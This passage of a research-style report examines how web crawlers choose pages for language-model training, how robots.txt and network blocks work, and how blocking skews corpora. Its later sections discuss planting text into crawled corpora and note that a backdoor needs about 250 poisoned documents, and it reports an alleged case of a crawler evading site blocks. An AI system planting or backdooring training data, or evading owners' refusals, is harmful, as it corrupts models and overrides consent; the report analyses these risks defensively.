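5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the training set is large enough.

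The simulation used ClueWeb22-A, a dataset of 900 million English pages and their links from a commercial search engine. The crawler started from 10,000 random pages and took 10,000 more in each round until it had 20 million. The scores came from the classifier built to select high-quality text for the DCLM corpus.

The researchers compared this crawler with two simpler ones, one that chose the pages with the most incoming links and one that chose pages at random. In some runs, the simpler crawlers collected 40 million pages, and the researchers kept the half that the classifier scored highest. An "oracle" run drew its 20 million pages from the best-scoring tenth of the dataset to show what a crawler with perfect knowledge could achieve.

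The researchers then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each set of 20 million pages and tested each model on 23 tasks. A score of 0 means random guessing.

| How the pages were chosen | Score | Share of the oracle's score |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, with access to all 900 million pages | 0.2239 | 100% |
| Craw4LLM | 0.2133 | 95.3% |
| Random crawl of 40 million, best half kept | 0.1964 | 87.7% |
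| Most-linked 40 million, best half kept | 0.1865 | 83.3% |
| Random crawl of 20 million | 0.1748 | 78.1% |
| Most-linked 20 million | 0.1556 | 69.5% |

Choosing the most-linked pages worked worse than choosing at random, so popularity was a poor guide to text quality, at least in this dataset. The test crawler counted the links to each page and used neither harmonic centrality nor domain budgets, so the result doesn't show that Common Crawl would do better with random selection.

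Yu and colleagues report that Craw4LLM matches a link-based crawler while crawling only 21% as many pages. The link-based crawler still hadn't caught up after collecting 80 million pages, so they extrapolated that it would need 96 million. The 21% also counts only the 20 million pages that Craw4LLM kept. Craw4LLM has to fetch a page before it can score it, and counting every fetch raises the figure to 48%, or about 46 million pages. Websites would therefore receive roughly half as many requests from Craw4LLM as from the link-based crawler.

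The advantage also varied by task. On reading comprehension, Craw4LLM scored 0.083, while the random crawl of 40 million pages scored 0.126. The simulation left out revisits, limits on request rates and the division of work among many machines, so it's unclear how much of the benefit would remain on the live web.

Such a rule would change an obscure page's chance of being crawled. In a hypothetical example, a crawler has found four pages and can crawl two.

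| Page | Incoming links | Predicted value | Link-based crawler | Craw4LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 5,000 | 0.90 | Takes it | Takes it |
| Shop homepage | 9,000 | 0.10 | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Tutorial on a personal site | 1 | 0.80 | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Parked page | 1 | 0.05 | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Craw4LLM needs only one link to find the tutorial, and then ranks it by its text. But the link has to be on a page that Craw4LLM crawls. If an excellent essay is linked only from the shop's homepage, Craw4LLM will never find it, because the crawler doesn't follow links from pages it leaves in the queue.

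A page with no incoming links can enter the crawl only as a starting page. In the simulation, each page had a one in 90,000 chance of being one. Yu and colleagues suspect that gaps in the dataset's links also limited the crawl as a whole. Nearly all of the first 13 million pages that Craw4LLM took were among the oracle's choices, but the match got worse after that. About 90 million pages were good enough to qualify, so the crawler apparently couldn't reach most of them through the links it had followed.

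Ranking by content would remove one obstacle that link-based ranking creates for planted pages. A page's predicted value depends on its own text, which the publisher controls, and a classifier trained to recognise useful writing doesn't check whether the writing is true or why somebody published it. Craw4LLM as published also doesn't limit the number of pages from one domain. A developer who ranked pages by content could reduce the risk by keeping such a limit.

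## How a site refuses a crawler, and whether the refusal holds

Site owners can ask a crawler to stay away, or they can block it. They ask through robots.txt, a file of rules that works only if the crawler follows it. With a network-level block, the server, a firewall or a content delivery network (a service that relays a site's traffic) rejects the crawler's requests for pages, whether or not the crawler follows robots.txt. Neither method removes text that a crawler has already captured.

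### The rules in robots.txt

Martijn Koster devised the rules in 1994. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, turned them into a proposed internet standard, RFC 9309. A robots.txt file contains groups of rules, and each group names one or more crawlers and lists the paths they may or may not fetch. This is an invented example:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/

User-agent: GPTBot
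Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/final/
```

A crawler looks for a group with its name, ignoring capital letters. If several groups name it, it combines their rules. If none does, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if that group doesn't exist, it may fetch everything. Within its group, the crawler follows the rule with the longest matching path, and it may fetch any path that matches no rule.

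| Crawler | Path | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | /essay.html | Barred | Its group bars the whole site |
| CCBot | /essay.html | Allowed | No rule in its group matches |
| CCBot | /drafts/final/essay.html | Allowed | The Allow path is longer than the Disallow path |
| CCBot | /search/results | Allowed | It has its own group, so the asterisk group doesn't apply |
| ClaudeBot | /search/results | Barred | No group names it, so the asterisk group applies |

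The owner probably meant to keep every crawler out of the search pages, but CCBot is allowed to fetch them. Anyone who adds a group for one crawler has to repeat in that group the general rules that should still apply to it. Each host also needs its own robots.txt file, so rules on www.example.com don't apply to blog.example.com.

Under the robots.txt standard, crawlers may keep a copy of a site's robots.txt file, but they should not normally use it for more than 24 hours. If an owner bars GPTBot at noon on Monday, GPTBot can fetch a page that evening and still comply, provided it is using a copy of the file saved that morning.

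If the server answers the request for robots.txt with an error code from 400 to 499, such as 404 (not found), the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the code is from 500 to 599, which signals a server failure, the crawler must treat the whole site as barred. If the failure lasts a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. A faulty server can therefore keep obedient crawlers away from a site whose owner never meant to refuse them.

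### How a barred page can still reach a developer

In the example, the site disallows GPTBot from fetching the essay but allows CCBot. Once CCBot captures the essay, it is in a public Common Crawl snapshot that OpenAI or anyone else can download without sending the site another request. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on filtered Common Crawl data, but that doesn't show that OpenAI uses recent snapshots.

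A developer could also apply the GPTBot rule to the Common Crawl snapshot. Common Crawl keeps the robots.txt files it fetches in a separate dataset, so the developer could look up each site's rules and drop the pages that its own crawler was not allowed to fetch. The robots.txt standard doesn't require this, because it covers only fetching. A site owner who wants to keep pages from reaching the developer through Common Crawl has to bar CCBot too.

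Barring a crawler from a page also affects other people's pages, because the crawler can't collect the links on a page it may not fetch. Suppose a university department bars CCBot from its staff directory, which links to 30 personal sites, and 20 of those sites also have links from pages that CCBot can fetch. CCBot can still find those 20, but the other ten may never enter the CrawlDb, even though their owners didn't bar it.

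A rule in robots.txt doesn't hide a page's URL, because other sites can link to the page and the file is public. Koster and colleagues warn that listing a path in the file makes it easier to discover, and they recommend a real access control, such as a login, for anything that needs protection.

### Which crawlers comply

Koster and colleagues state that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores them still receives the page.

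The best-known accusation is against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler, allegedly by using undeclared user agents and changing networks. Cloudflare sells blocking tools, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. The case is also weak evidence about crawlers that collect training data, because Perplexity fetches pages to answer questions.

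Cloudflare has claimed more broadly, and with less support, that when a site's robots.txt and its enforced rules disagree, some crawlers use the mismatch as a reason to ignore the owner's preferences or try to get around the block. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* objects that Cloudflare doesn't name the crawlers, give a number or explain how it knows.

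A single site's server logs can show some violations, but they are easy to misread. A fetch within 24 hours of a new rule may be legitimate, and the standard always allows requests for robots.txt itself.

Showing that a crawler obeys robots.txt is harder than showing that it doesn't, because a crawler that skips a barred site might have stayed away anyway. Suppose researchers set up 200 similar sites and bar a crawler from half of them. If it fetches pages from 30 of the open sites and none of the barred ones, it almost certainly follows the rules. If it visits only two of the open sites, its absence from the barred ones is much weaker evidence. A crawler that ignored robots.txt and visited 2% of sites at random would miss all 100 barred sites about 13% of the time. Testing crawlers that visit rarely therefore requires many more sites, and no test of this kind can identify a scraper that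 poses as an ordinary browser.

### Blocks enforced by the network

A network-level block sends the crawler an error code, such as 403 (forbidden), instead of the page. The text then stays out of the snapshot unless the crawler gets it another way.

The server still has to recognise the crawler, and published network addresses identify only crawlers that are open about who they are. One proposed solution is Web Bot Auth, in which a crawler signs each request and the server checks the signature against a cryptographic key that the crawler's operator has published. Chowdhury reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026 as a document intended to become a standard. A signature proves who sent a request, but a scraper can leave its requests unsigned.

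Blocks also catch automated visitors that no site owner singled out. For *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) used software that controls a browser to visit the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites on a standard ranking. They visited each homepage with Chromium and Firefox, using each browser both with a visible window and in "headless" mode, without one. All 40,000 visits came from one data centre in Nuremberg between 27 February and 2 March 2026.

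The study counted a response of 403, 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable) as a soft block. Headless Chromium received one from 15.2% of sites, compared with 7.2% for Chromium with a window and 6.8% for both versions of Firefox. These are percentages of all sites, including more than 2,000 that failed for unrelated reasons, such as a dead address. Among the sites that returned either a page or a soft block, the rates were about 22% for headless Chromium and 10% for Chromium with a window.

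Headless Chromium did worse mainly because its request headers identified it as headless. The researchers revisited 798 sites that had returned a 403 only to headless Chromium, using request headers that matched the ordinary browser's. Of the 784 that responded, 75% now sent the page.

The chance of a block depended mostly on the company that hosted or relayed the site:

| Provider | Sites in the sample | Share that blocked at least one browser setup |
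|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,128 | 37.0% |
| Akamai | 417 | 26.4% |
| Amazon | 1,720 | 16.3% |
| Fastly | 321 | 15.6% |
| Microsoft | 162 | 14.8% |
| Google | 531 | 5.1% |

Popularity had a statistically detectable but tiny effect, at −0.07 on a scale where 0 means no relationship. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default in its free plans, and Gundelach and colleagues suggest this is one reason for its high rate. Cloudflare's share of network addresses rises from 14.5% among the top 1,000 sites to 37.6% across the top million. Less popular sites may therefore meet its defaults more often, though the study measured blocking only in the top 10,000.

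The rates can't be applied directly to CCBot or GPTBot, because the test browsers did not identify themselves as any known crawler, and a provider may admit a crawler it recognises or block it by name. Of the 110 Akamai sites that blocked a browser, 103 sent a generic error with no sign of bot detection, so someone checking a crawler's error records to find out why a page is missing could easily mistake a block for a fault.

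### What Cloudflare changed in July 2025

Cloudflare relays traffic for about a fifth of the web, so its settings can determine what a crawler receives from millions of sites. Cloudflare (2025) announced on 1 July that it had become the first internet infrastructure provider to block AI crawlers by default, though the change was narrower than that description suggests.

When an owner signed up a new domain, Cloudflare asked whether they wanted to allow AI crawlers. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) describes the new default as blocking training crawlers on these domains unless the owner decided otherwise. Existing customers could still block AI crawlers with a one-click option, which Cloudflare had introduced in September 2024 and more than a million of them had already chosen. All customers could also block AI crawlers only on the parts of a site that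 carried ads.

The setting did not block every crawler that collects training text. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules* that it blocked crawlers used only for training. It also blocked some unverified bots that behaved similarly, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*. Cloudflare left out Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, which serve both search and training, because blocking them could have made a site harder to find.

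On the same day, Cloudflare began a private test of Pay Per Crawl, which lets an owner allow, charge or block each crawler that Cloudflare identifies. When the owner sets a charge, the crawler first receives the code 402 (payment required) and gets the page only if it pays. Cloudflare handles the payment.

A year later, Cloudflare said it was starting to replace this with Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare considered the number of fetches a poor measure of a page's value and called the new system an experiment with two companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Payment for appearing in answers suits live search better than training, because an answer based on training data can rarely be traced to one page.

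### What had changed by late 2026

In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced stricter Cloudflare rules for crawlers with more than one purpose. From 15 September, any site that blocked crawling for training would also have blocked Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, even when they crawled for search. Cloudflare then held talks with the crawlers' operators and changed the plan.

Cloudflare now offers separate controls for search, training and AI agents. The training control has a new option, Disallow AI Training, which blocks crawlers that only collect training text but admits certain crawlers that also serve search. To qualify, an operator must meet four conditions or commit to a date for meeting them. Two of the conditions are that it offers sites a way to opt out of training and publicly assures them that opting out won't lower their search ranking. Cloudflare says Apple, Google and Microsoft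 qualify.

| | July 2025 | From 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New domains | Training crawlers blocked unless the owner allows them | Suggested settings disallow training on sites with ads and allow it on other sites |
| Existing customers | Can choose to block | Those already blocking training move to Disallow AI Training |
| Crawlers used only for training | Blocked when the setting is on | Blocked under Disallow AI Training |
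| Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot | Exempt | Admitted for search under Disallow AI Training, but stopped if the owner chooses Block |

When a site chooses Cloudflare's Disallow AI Training setting, Cloudflare blocks GPTBot but still lets Googlebot fetch the page, and only a Google-Extended rule asks Google not to train on the text. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* reports that the setting can't yet send Microsoft a similar request, which Microsoft aims to support in early 2027. Until then, site owners have to add Microsoft's NOARCHIVE tag to their pages.

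Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file combined the line "Allow: /" with a separate, nonstandard signal that the owner did not want the text used for training. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, lets crawlers read such extra lines but doesn't require them to, so a crawler that follows only the standard may fetch the whole site.

Cloudflare is replacing that file with Bot Preference Sync, which writes robots.txt rules to match the owner's settings. Those settings apply to categories of crawlers, not individual ones. The owner who described the tool in Search Engine Journal allows GPTBot but not Meta's training crawler, so he would have to turn the tool off and write the file himself. Cloudflare also decides which category a crawler belongs to. A setting named "training" may or may not include CCBot, so an owner who wants to keep text out of Common Crawl should check how Cloudflare classifies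 it.

### What a refusal does not undo

A new rule or block affects only future requests. If a site bars CCBot in October 2026, its previously captured pages remain in Common Crawl's earlier snapshots. The Dolma 3 corpus draws on snapshots up to the end of 2024, so anyone who rebuilt it today from the same files would still get the site's old text.

If Common Crawl deleted a site's captures from its servers, the text would remain in the copies developers had already downloaded and in corpora and models built from them. Each corpus builder would have to remove it separately. A builder can respect a later refusal by dropping the site's old captures during curation, but has to choose to do so, because an old snapshot doesn't show that the owner has since changed the rules.

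A site owner who finds and deletes planted text can help corpus builders find the affected captures by telling them which URLs carried the text and when.

Copies of a page on other sites are subject to those sites' rules. If a newspaper bars CCBot but a partner site republishes its articles and admits the crawler, the text can still enter a snapshot under the partner's URL. A builder who removes the newspaper's domain from a corpus would miss those copies, so they would also need to search for the text.

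Developers can also license text from a publisher and receive it without crawling the site. Some publishers block crawlers partly to get such deals. In Cloudflare's 2025 announcement, Neil Vogel, chief executive of the publisher Dotdash Meredith, said the company could now give access only to AI partners willing to make fair arrangements. A block on a publisher's site is therefore poor evidence that its articles are missing from a model's training data.

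## Which sites block AI crawlers, and how that changes the sample

Most websites allow AI crawlers, but a large share of the best-known news sites block them. The text that crawlers can still collect therefore differs from the web as a whole. Researchers have measured in detail which sites block crawlers, but they have much weaker evidence that blocking has changed what training corpora contain.

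Nearly all published blocking rates come from robots.txt files, which anyone can read. These rates miss sites that use only a network-level block.

### Growth since 2023

Few sites blocked CCBot before chatbots became popular. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that about 3% of sites with a known political audience did so in September 2022. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot would follow robots.txt. By the end of that year, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to a finding by Fletcher cited in *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026).

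In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 domains that had supplied text to the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. According to Chowdhury, they found that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the tokens in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later. Among the most actively maintained domains, the restrictions covered more than a quarter of the tokens. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, but CCBot follows robots.txt, so a restriction that appears only in a site's terms doesn't keep its pages out of a snapshot.

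In August and September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million sites that Chrome users visited most. Of these sites, 10.6% completely barred GPTBot, more than barred any other AI crawler. For comparison, 4.0% barred Googlebot, so some of these sites may have been refusing crawlers in general.

Several surveys from 2026 give newer figures. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports an analysis by the company BuzzStream of almost 100 leading British and American news sites, and Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* breaks down the results by crawler. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, checked 11,100 sites in September. The Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026) reports that the research firm Piperic checked 71.5 million sites in November.

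| Date | Sites checked | Bar GPTBot | Bar CCBot | Bar ClaudeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | The million most visited | 10.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| January 2026 | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | 62% | 75% | 69% |
| September 2026 | 11,100 sites | 8.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | 71.5 million sites | 4.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

Popular sites block AI crawlers more often than obscure ones, so surveys that include many obscure sites find lower rates. The lower rates at the bottom of the table therefore don't mean that blocking declined in 2026. The surveys also count blocking differently. Ahrefs, a marketing software company, found that 5.89% of about 140 million sites blocked GPTBot. Its count is undated and includes sites that bar every crawler.

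Blocking has continued to spread among leading news sites. Tobitt reports that 61 of 106 British and American sites (58%) blocked at least one AI crawler in February 2024 and 79% did in January 2026, although the two surveys used somewhat different lists of sites.

Some publishers have also switched from listing the crawlers they refuse to listing the ones they accept. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that the switch raised the number of user agents People Inc. blocked from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. A survey that searches for the name GPTBot could miss such a site, because a general rule can bar GPTBot without naming it.

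Server logs seem to show a far steeper change. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Search Crawler Passes 55% Coverage In Hostinger Study* reports that the hosting company Hostinger examined requests to more than 5 million sites over three six-day periods. GPTBot's coverage fell from 84% of the sites to 12%, which Hostinger took as a sign that more sites were blocking it. But robots.txt rules on 5% or 10% of sites can't explain a fall of 72 percentage points. Network-level blocks might explain more of it, or OpenAI may have sent GPTBot to fewer sites.

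### Sites, pages and tokens

The share of sites that block a crawler can differ greatly from the share of pages or tokens the crawler loses. Suppose a sample has ten sites. One has 900 pages of 500 words each, and the other nine have 100 pages each, averaging 1,000 words per page. If the large site blocks a crawler, the crawler loses 10% of the sites, 50% of the pages and 33% of the words.

*Consent in Crisis* found that restrictive rules were more common among the domains that supplied the most text. Lawenda reports that 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens had such rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same corpora. A count of domains would therefore have understated how much text was restricted.

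Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb corpus that a classifier selected for educational quality. They sampled 25,000 URLs from each release since 2015, all on domains in the top million, and checked whether each site's rules still let CCBot fetch them. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that CCBot could no longer fetch by August 2025, though only 9.5% of the top million sites barred it completely.

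The two percentages measure slightly different things, because a site can block CCBot from one page without blocking it from all of them. Even so, the sites that block CCBot apparently supplied a disproportionately large share of this text. Surveys rarely report the share of pages that are blocked, which would be the most useful figure for estimating what is missing from a snapshot.

### Popularity, type of site and country

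Among the top million sites, more popular sites are more likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 13.4% of the top 100,000 sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. By category, the rate was above 14% for entertainment and for news and politics, 9.0% for education, and 4.0% for shopping.

Lawenda included much less popular sites. In October 2026 he crawled the 3.4 million reachable domains that Common Crawl had recorded under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country codes. Sites on a standard popularity list opted out of AI training 3.6 to 13 times as often as unlisted ones.

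A site counted as opting out if it barred an AI crawler or used some other signal against training. The rate ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. Most of that difference comes from Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for merchants. By default, it adds a line to each shop's robots.txt file asking AI developers not to train on the text. Without that line, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the line appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, so Shoptet's update could have more than quadrupled the Czech rate within weeks.

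Shoptet's line sets terms for how developers may use the text but doesn't bar any crawler from fetching it. CCBot can still capture these shops' pages, so their opt-outs change a corpus only if its builder respects the line. Lawenda found that even among sites that bar a named AI crawler, only 18% to 53% also bar CCBot, depending on the country. A high opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence that Common Crawl has lost a country's pages.

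Piperic found that a Cloudflare setting also explains most blocks on GPTBot. On 71% of the sites that block GPTBot, the list of blocked crawlers is identical to the one Cloudflare inserts when an owner turns on its managed robots.txt file. Without those sites, the share of sites worldwide that block GPTBot would fall from 4.8% to 1.4%. Cloudflare's list also blocks CCBot, so owners who use it keep their pages out of Common Crawl too.

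Reliance on Cloudflare's list varies by country. In Indonesia, 17.3% of sites block GPTBot, and the list accounts for 95% of those blocks. Only 1.7% of Japanese sites block it. Piperic's national rates may not be representative, though, because more than half of its 71.5 million sites couldn't be assigned to a country.

### Politics and factual accuracy

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses outlets' political bias and accuracy. Of these, 34.2% barred GPTBot.

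| Rating by Media Bias/Fact Check | Bar GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Right-leaning sites no longer appear to block much less than left-leaning ones when politics is measured differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified about 15,000 sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a mixed audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mainly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mainly by Republicans. Both measures suggest that sites near the political centre block more often.

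### Reputable news and misinformation sites

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of reliable and unreliable sites. It covers 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, selected using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The researchers requested each site's robots.txt from seven locations around the world and checked whether it barred any of 63 AI crawlers from the whole site.

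Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have the file. As a share of all working sites, about 58% of reputable sites and 7% of misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. The reputable sites' files named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, compared with 0.77 for the misinformation sites.

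For earlier dates, the researchers used copies of the files from the Internet Archive:

| Date | Reputable sites that bar GPTBot | Reputable sites that bar CCBot | Misinformation sites that bar GPTBot | Misinformation sites that bar CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 16.3% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 45.1% | 32.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 52.8% | 40.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
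| September 2024 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 52.0% | 47.9% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

The share of reputable sites blocking GPTBot hardly changed after May 2024, but the share blocking CCBot kept rising until early 2025. Publishers apparently took longer to notice Common Crawl's crawler, or to decide that blocking OpenAI's wasn't enough.

Reputable sites tend to be more popular, which could explain part of the gap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues concluded that popularity alone doesn't explain it, but they had few popular misinformation sites to compare. Only 14 misinformation sites in the top 10,000 were accessible, and ten of those set no limits on AI crawlers. The researchers also acknowledged that an organisation's size and business model may matter.

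The researchers also tested for network-level blocks by requesting each site's homepage under an ordinary name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Among sites that answered the ordinary request, 24.8% of the reputable ones and 25.6% of the misinformation ones refused the request under the name ClaudeBot. For Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites may therefore be less open than their robots.txt files suggest. The test didn't include the name of Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for Common Crawl.

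### Why publishers might reverse a block

Publishers have commercial reasons to block AI crawlers, but blocking can also leave them with fewer visitors. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied 30 large newspaper sites. About 75% blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 60% of the top 500 news sites and fewer than 10% of leading retailers.

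The newspapers began blocking at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare each one's traffic with that of newspapers that hadn't yet blocked any AI crawler or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. They found a similar drop in a panel of households' browsing, which suggests that some of the missing visitors were people, but the panel estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and they found no decline among sites ranked 101st to 500th.

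Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention blocked publishers less often, so fewer people visit their sites. That explanation fits live search better than training, because blocking a training crawler doesn't change a model already trained on the site. The analysis also ends in May 2024, when chatbots sent few visitors to news sites. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, so pages missing from one snapshot may return in a later one.

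Publishers also use blocks to negotiate. An executive at Reuters, which has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta, told Digiday that the agency's robots.txt rules encourage AI companies to discuss access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers blocked other popular AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's, a difference they attribute to licensing deals.

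### The arithmetic of a changed sample

If reputable sites block crawlers more often than other sites do, their share of the remaining pages falls. Suppose a crawler captures 100 pages, 90 from reputable sites and 10 from others. Then the sites hosting 60% of the reputable pages and 10% of the other pages block it. That leaves 36 reputable pages and 9 others. The other sites supply 9 of the 45 remaining pages, so their share has doubled from 10% to 20% even though they have lost a page.

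The same calculation works for any starting share if it uses odds, the number of other pages for each reputable page:

new odds = old odds × (1 − blocking rate of other sites) / (1 − blocking rate of reputable sites)

In the example, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, because 0.9/0.4 is 2.25. The blocking rates of 60% and 10% are similar to those Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found when they counted sites that block at least one AI crawler. Their May 2025 rates for CCBot alone, 48.3% and 3.1%, multiply the odds by 1.87, so a group that started with 10% of the pages would end up with about 17%.

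These calculations assume that the sites that block have as many pages as the ones that don't, and that nobody responds to the loss. Changing those assumptions gives very different results:

| What happens in the invented example | Reputable pages | Other pages | Other sites' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| The reputable sites that block hold 80% of their group's pages | 18 | 9 | 33% |
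| The crawler replaces the lost pages in the proportions that remain | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| The crawler replaces them only from reputable sites that still admit it | 91 | 9 | 9% |
| The crawler replaces them only from other sites | 36 | 64 | 64% |
| Licences restore half of the blocked reputable pages | 63 | 9 | 12.5% |
| The corpus builder adds four snapshots from before the blocking | 396 | 49 | 11% |
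| The corpus builder uses each reputable page 2.25 times | 81 | 9 | 10% |

Crawlers probably replace many of the lost pages. Common Crawl's snapshots stayed about the same size from February to August 2026. GPTBot's requests grew by 147% between July 2024 and July 2025, according to Bandara and colleagues, while more sites were refusing it. It is harder to determine where the extra fetches go. CCBot's domain budgets limit how many more pages it can take from any one site, but its ranking could still lead it to other well-known sites.

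A licence gives access only to the company that signs it. If a newspaper licenses its articles to OpenAI and blocks CCBot, its new articles can reach OpenAI's models but not an open corpus built from Common Crawl. Blocking could therefore change open corpora more than the private corpora of companies that can afford licences.

Old snapshots remain available to everyone, but they contain nothing about events after the block began. Repeating reputable pages restores the balance between the groups, but it also doesn't recover any missing articles.

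### Evidence from Common Crawl and FineWeb

Lawenda provides direct evidence that blocking removes sites from Common Crawl. He drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry's public list of all its domains, then compared the sites that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026 with those it hadn't. Among reachable sites, 0.35% of the 2,010 that Common Crawl had recorded blocked CCBot, compared with 2.75% of the 5,777 it hadn't recorded.

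These percentages correspond to about 7 and 159 sites, so nearly all the sites that barred CCBot were missing. A survey based on Common Crawl's list would therefore give an opt-out rate of 2.94% instead of the 4.30% in the random sample. But more than 97% of the missing sites didn't bar CCBot by name. For an ordinary Slovak site, how the crawler discovers and selects pages probably matters much more than robots.txt.

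It is harder to tell whether the text has changed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from hyperpartisan sites rose, but the paper gives different figures for the increase. In one passage, the share rises from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. In another, the combined share rises from 27.7% to 31.0%. The hyperpartisan figures are presumably shares of the text from politically rated sites, since they are too high to be shares of the whole corpus.

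The figures show a change in the same direction, but they don't show that blocking caused it. Few sites blocked CCBot before 2023, so blocking can't explain much of what changed between 2020 and 2022. Common Crawl's sampling, the sites' own output and FineWeb's filters could all have affected the result. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explicitly make no causal claim.

Highly rated news outlets supplied 0.46% of FineWeb even in 2020, far less than the 90% of pages that reputable sites supplied in the invented example. If all of those outlets disappeared, the shares of other sources would barely change. Blocking by news sites matters more for particular subjects, such as elections, where those outlets may supply much of the accurate text.

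Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the corpus had become less educational. They used the classifier that built FineWeb-Edu to score 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015. The share of tokens that passed the classifier's threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. On this measure, blocking hasn't reduced quality, although the classifier doesn't check whether a passage is true.

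A stronger test would follow individual sites. Researchers could use Common Crawl's archived robots.txt files to find when each site first barred CCBot. They could then compare the change in the site's FineWeb token count after that date with the change for similar sites that never barred it. If the counts fell sharply only for sites that barred CCBot, blocking would be the likely cause. Researchers could then add up the losses by subject and type of source.

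### What blocking elsewhere means for a planted page

When other sites block a crawler, a planted page can make up a larger share of the sample without becoming more likely to be in it. Suppose one of the 10 pages from other sites in the example was planted, and its site still admits the crawler. The crawler captures that page either way, but it is one page in 100 before the blocking and one in 45 afterwards.

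When other sites block a crawler, a planted page's chance of capture might rise if the crawler uses the freed fetches to visit more obscure sites. With CCBot, that would help only if the page had been left out for lack of room. It wouldn't help a page that CCBot has never discovered, or one whose domain has already used up its budget. Blocking can also make a planted page harder to discover, because CCBot loses the links on the blocked pages.

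A larger share of the sample also doesn't necessarily make planted text more effective. A backdoor that needs about 250 documents, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, still needs about that many after thousands of newspapers have blocked the crawler.

The share of planted pages may matter more when they make a false claim that accurate pages contradict. Suppose a corpus would have contained ten pages about a little-known company, eight accurate and two planted. If five of the accurate pages are on sites that block the crawler, the planted share rises from 20% to 40%. The effect on a model would depend on what else it had learned. Overall statistics for a corpus of billions of pages wouldn't reveal this change, so a builder who wants to detect it has to check individual subjects for sources that have disappeared since earlier snapshots.

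## Planted text that has been traced into snapshots and corpora

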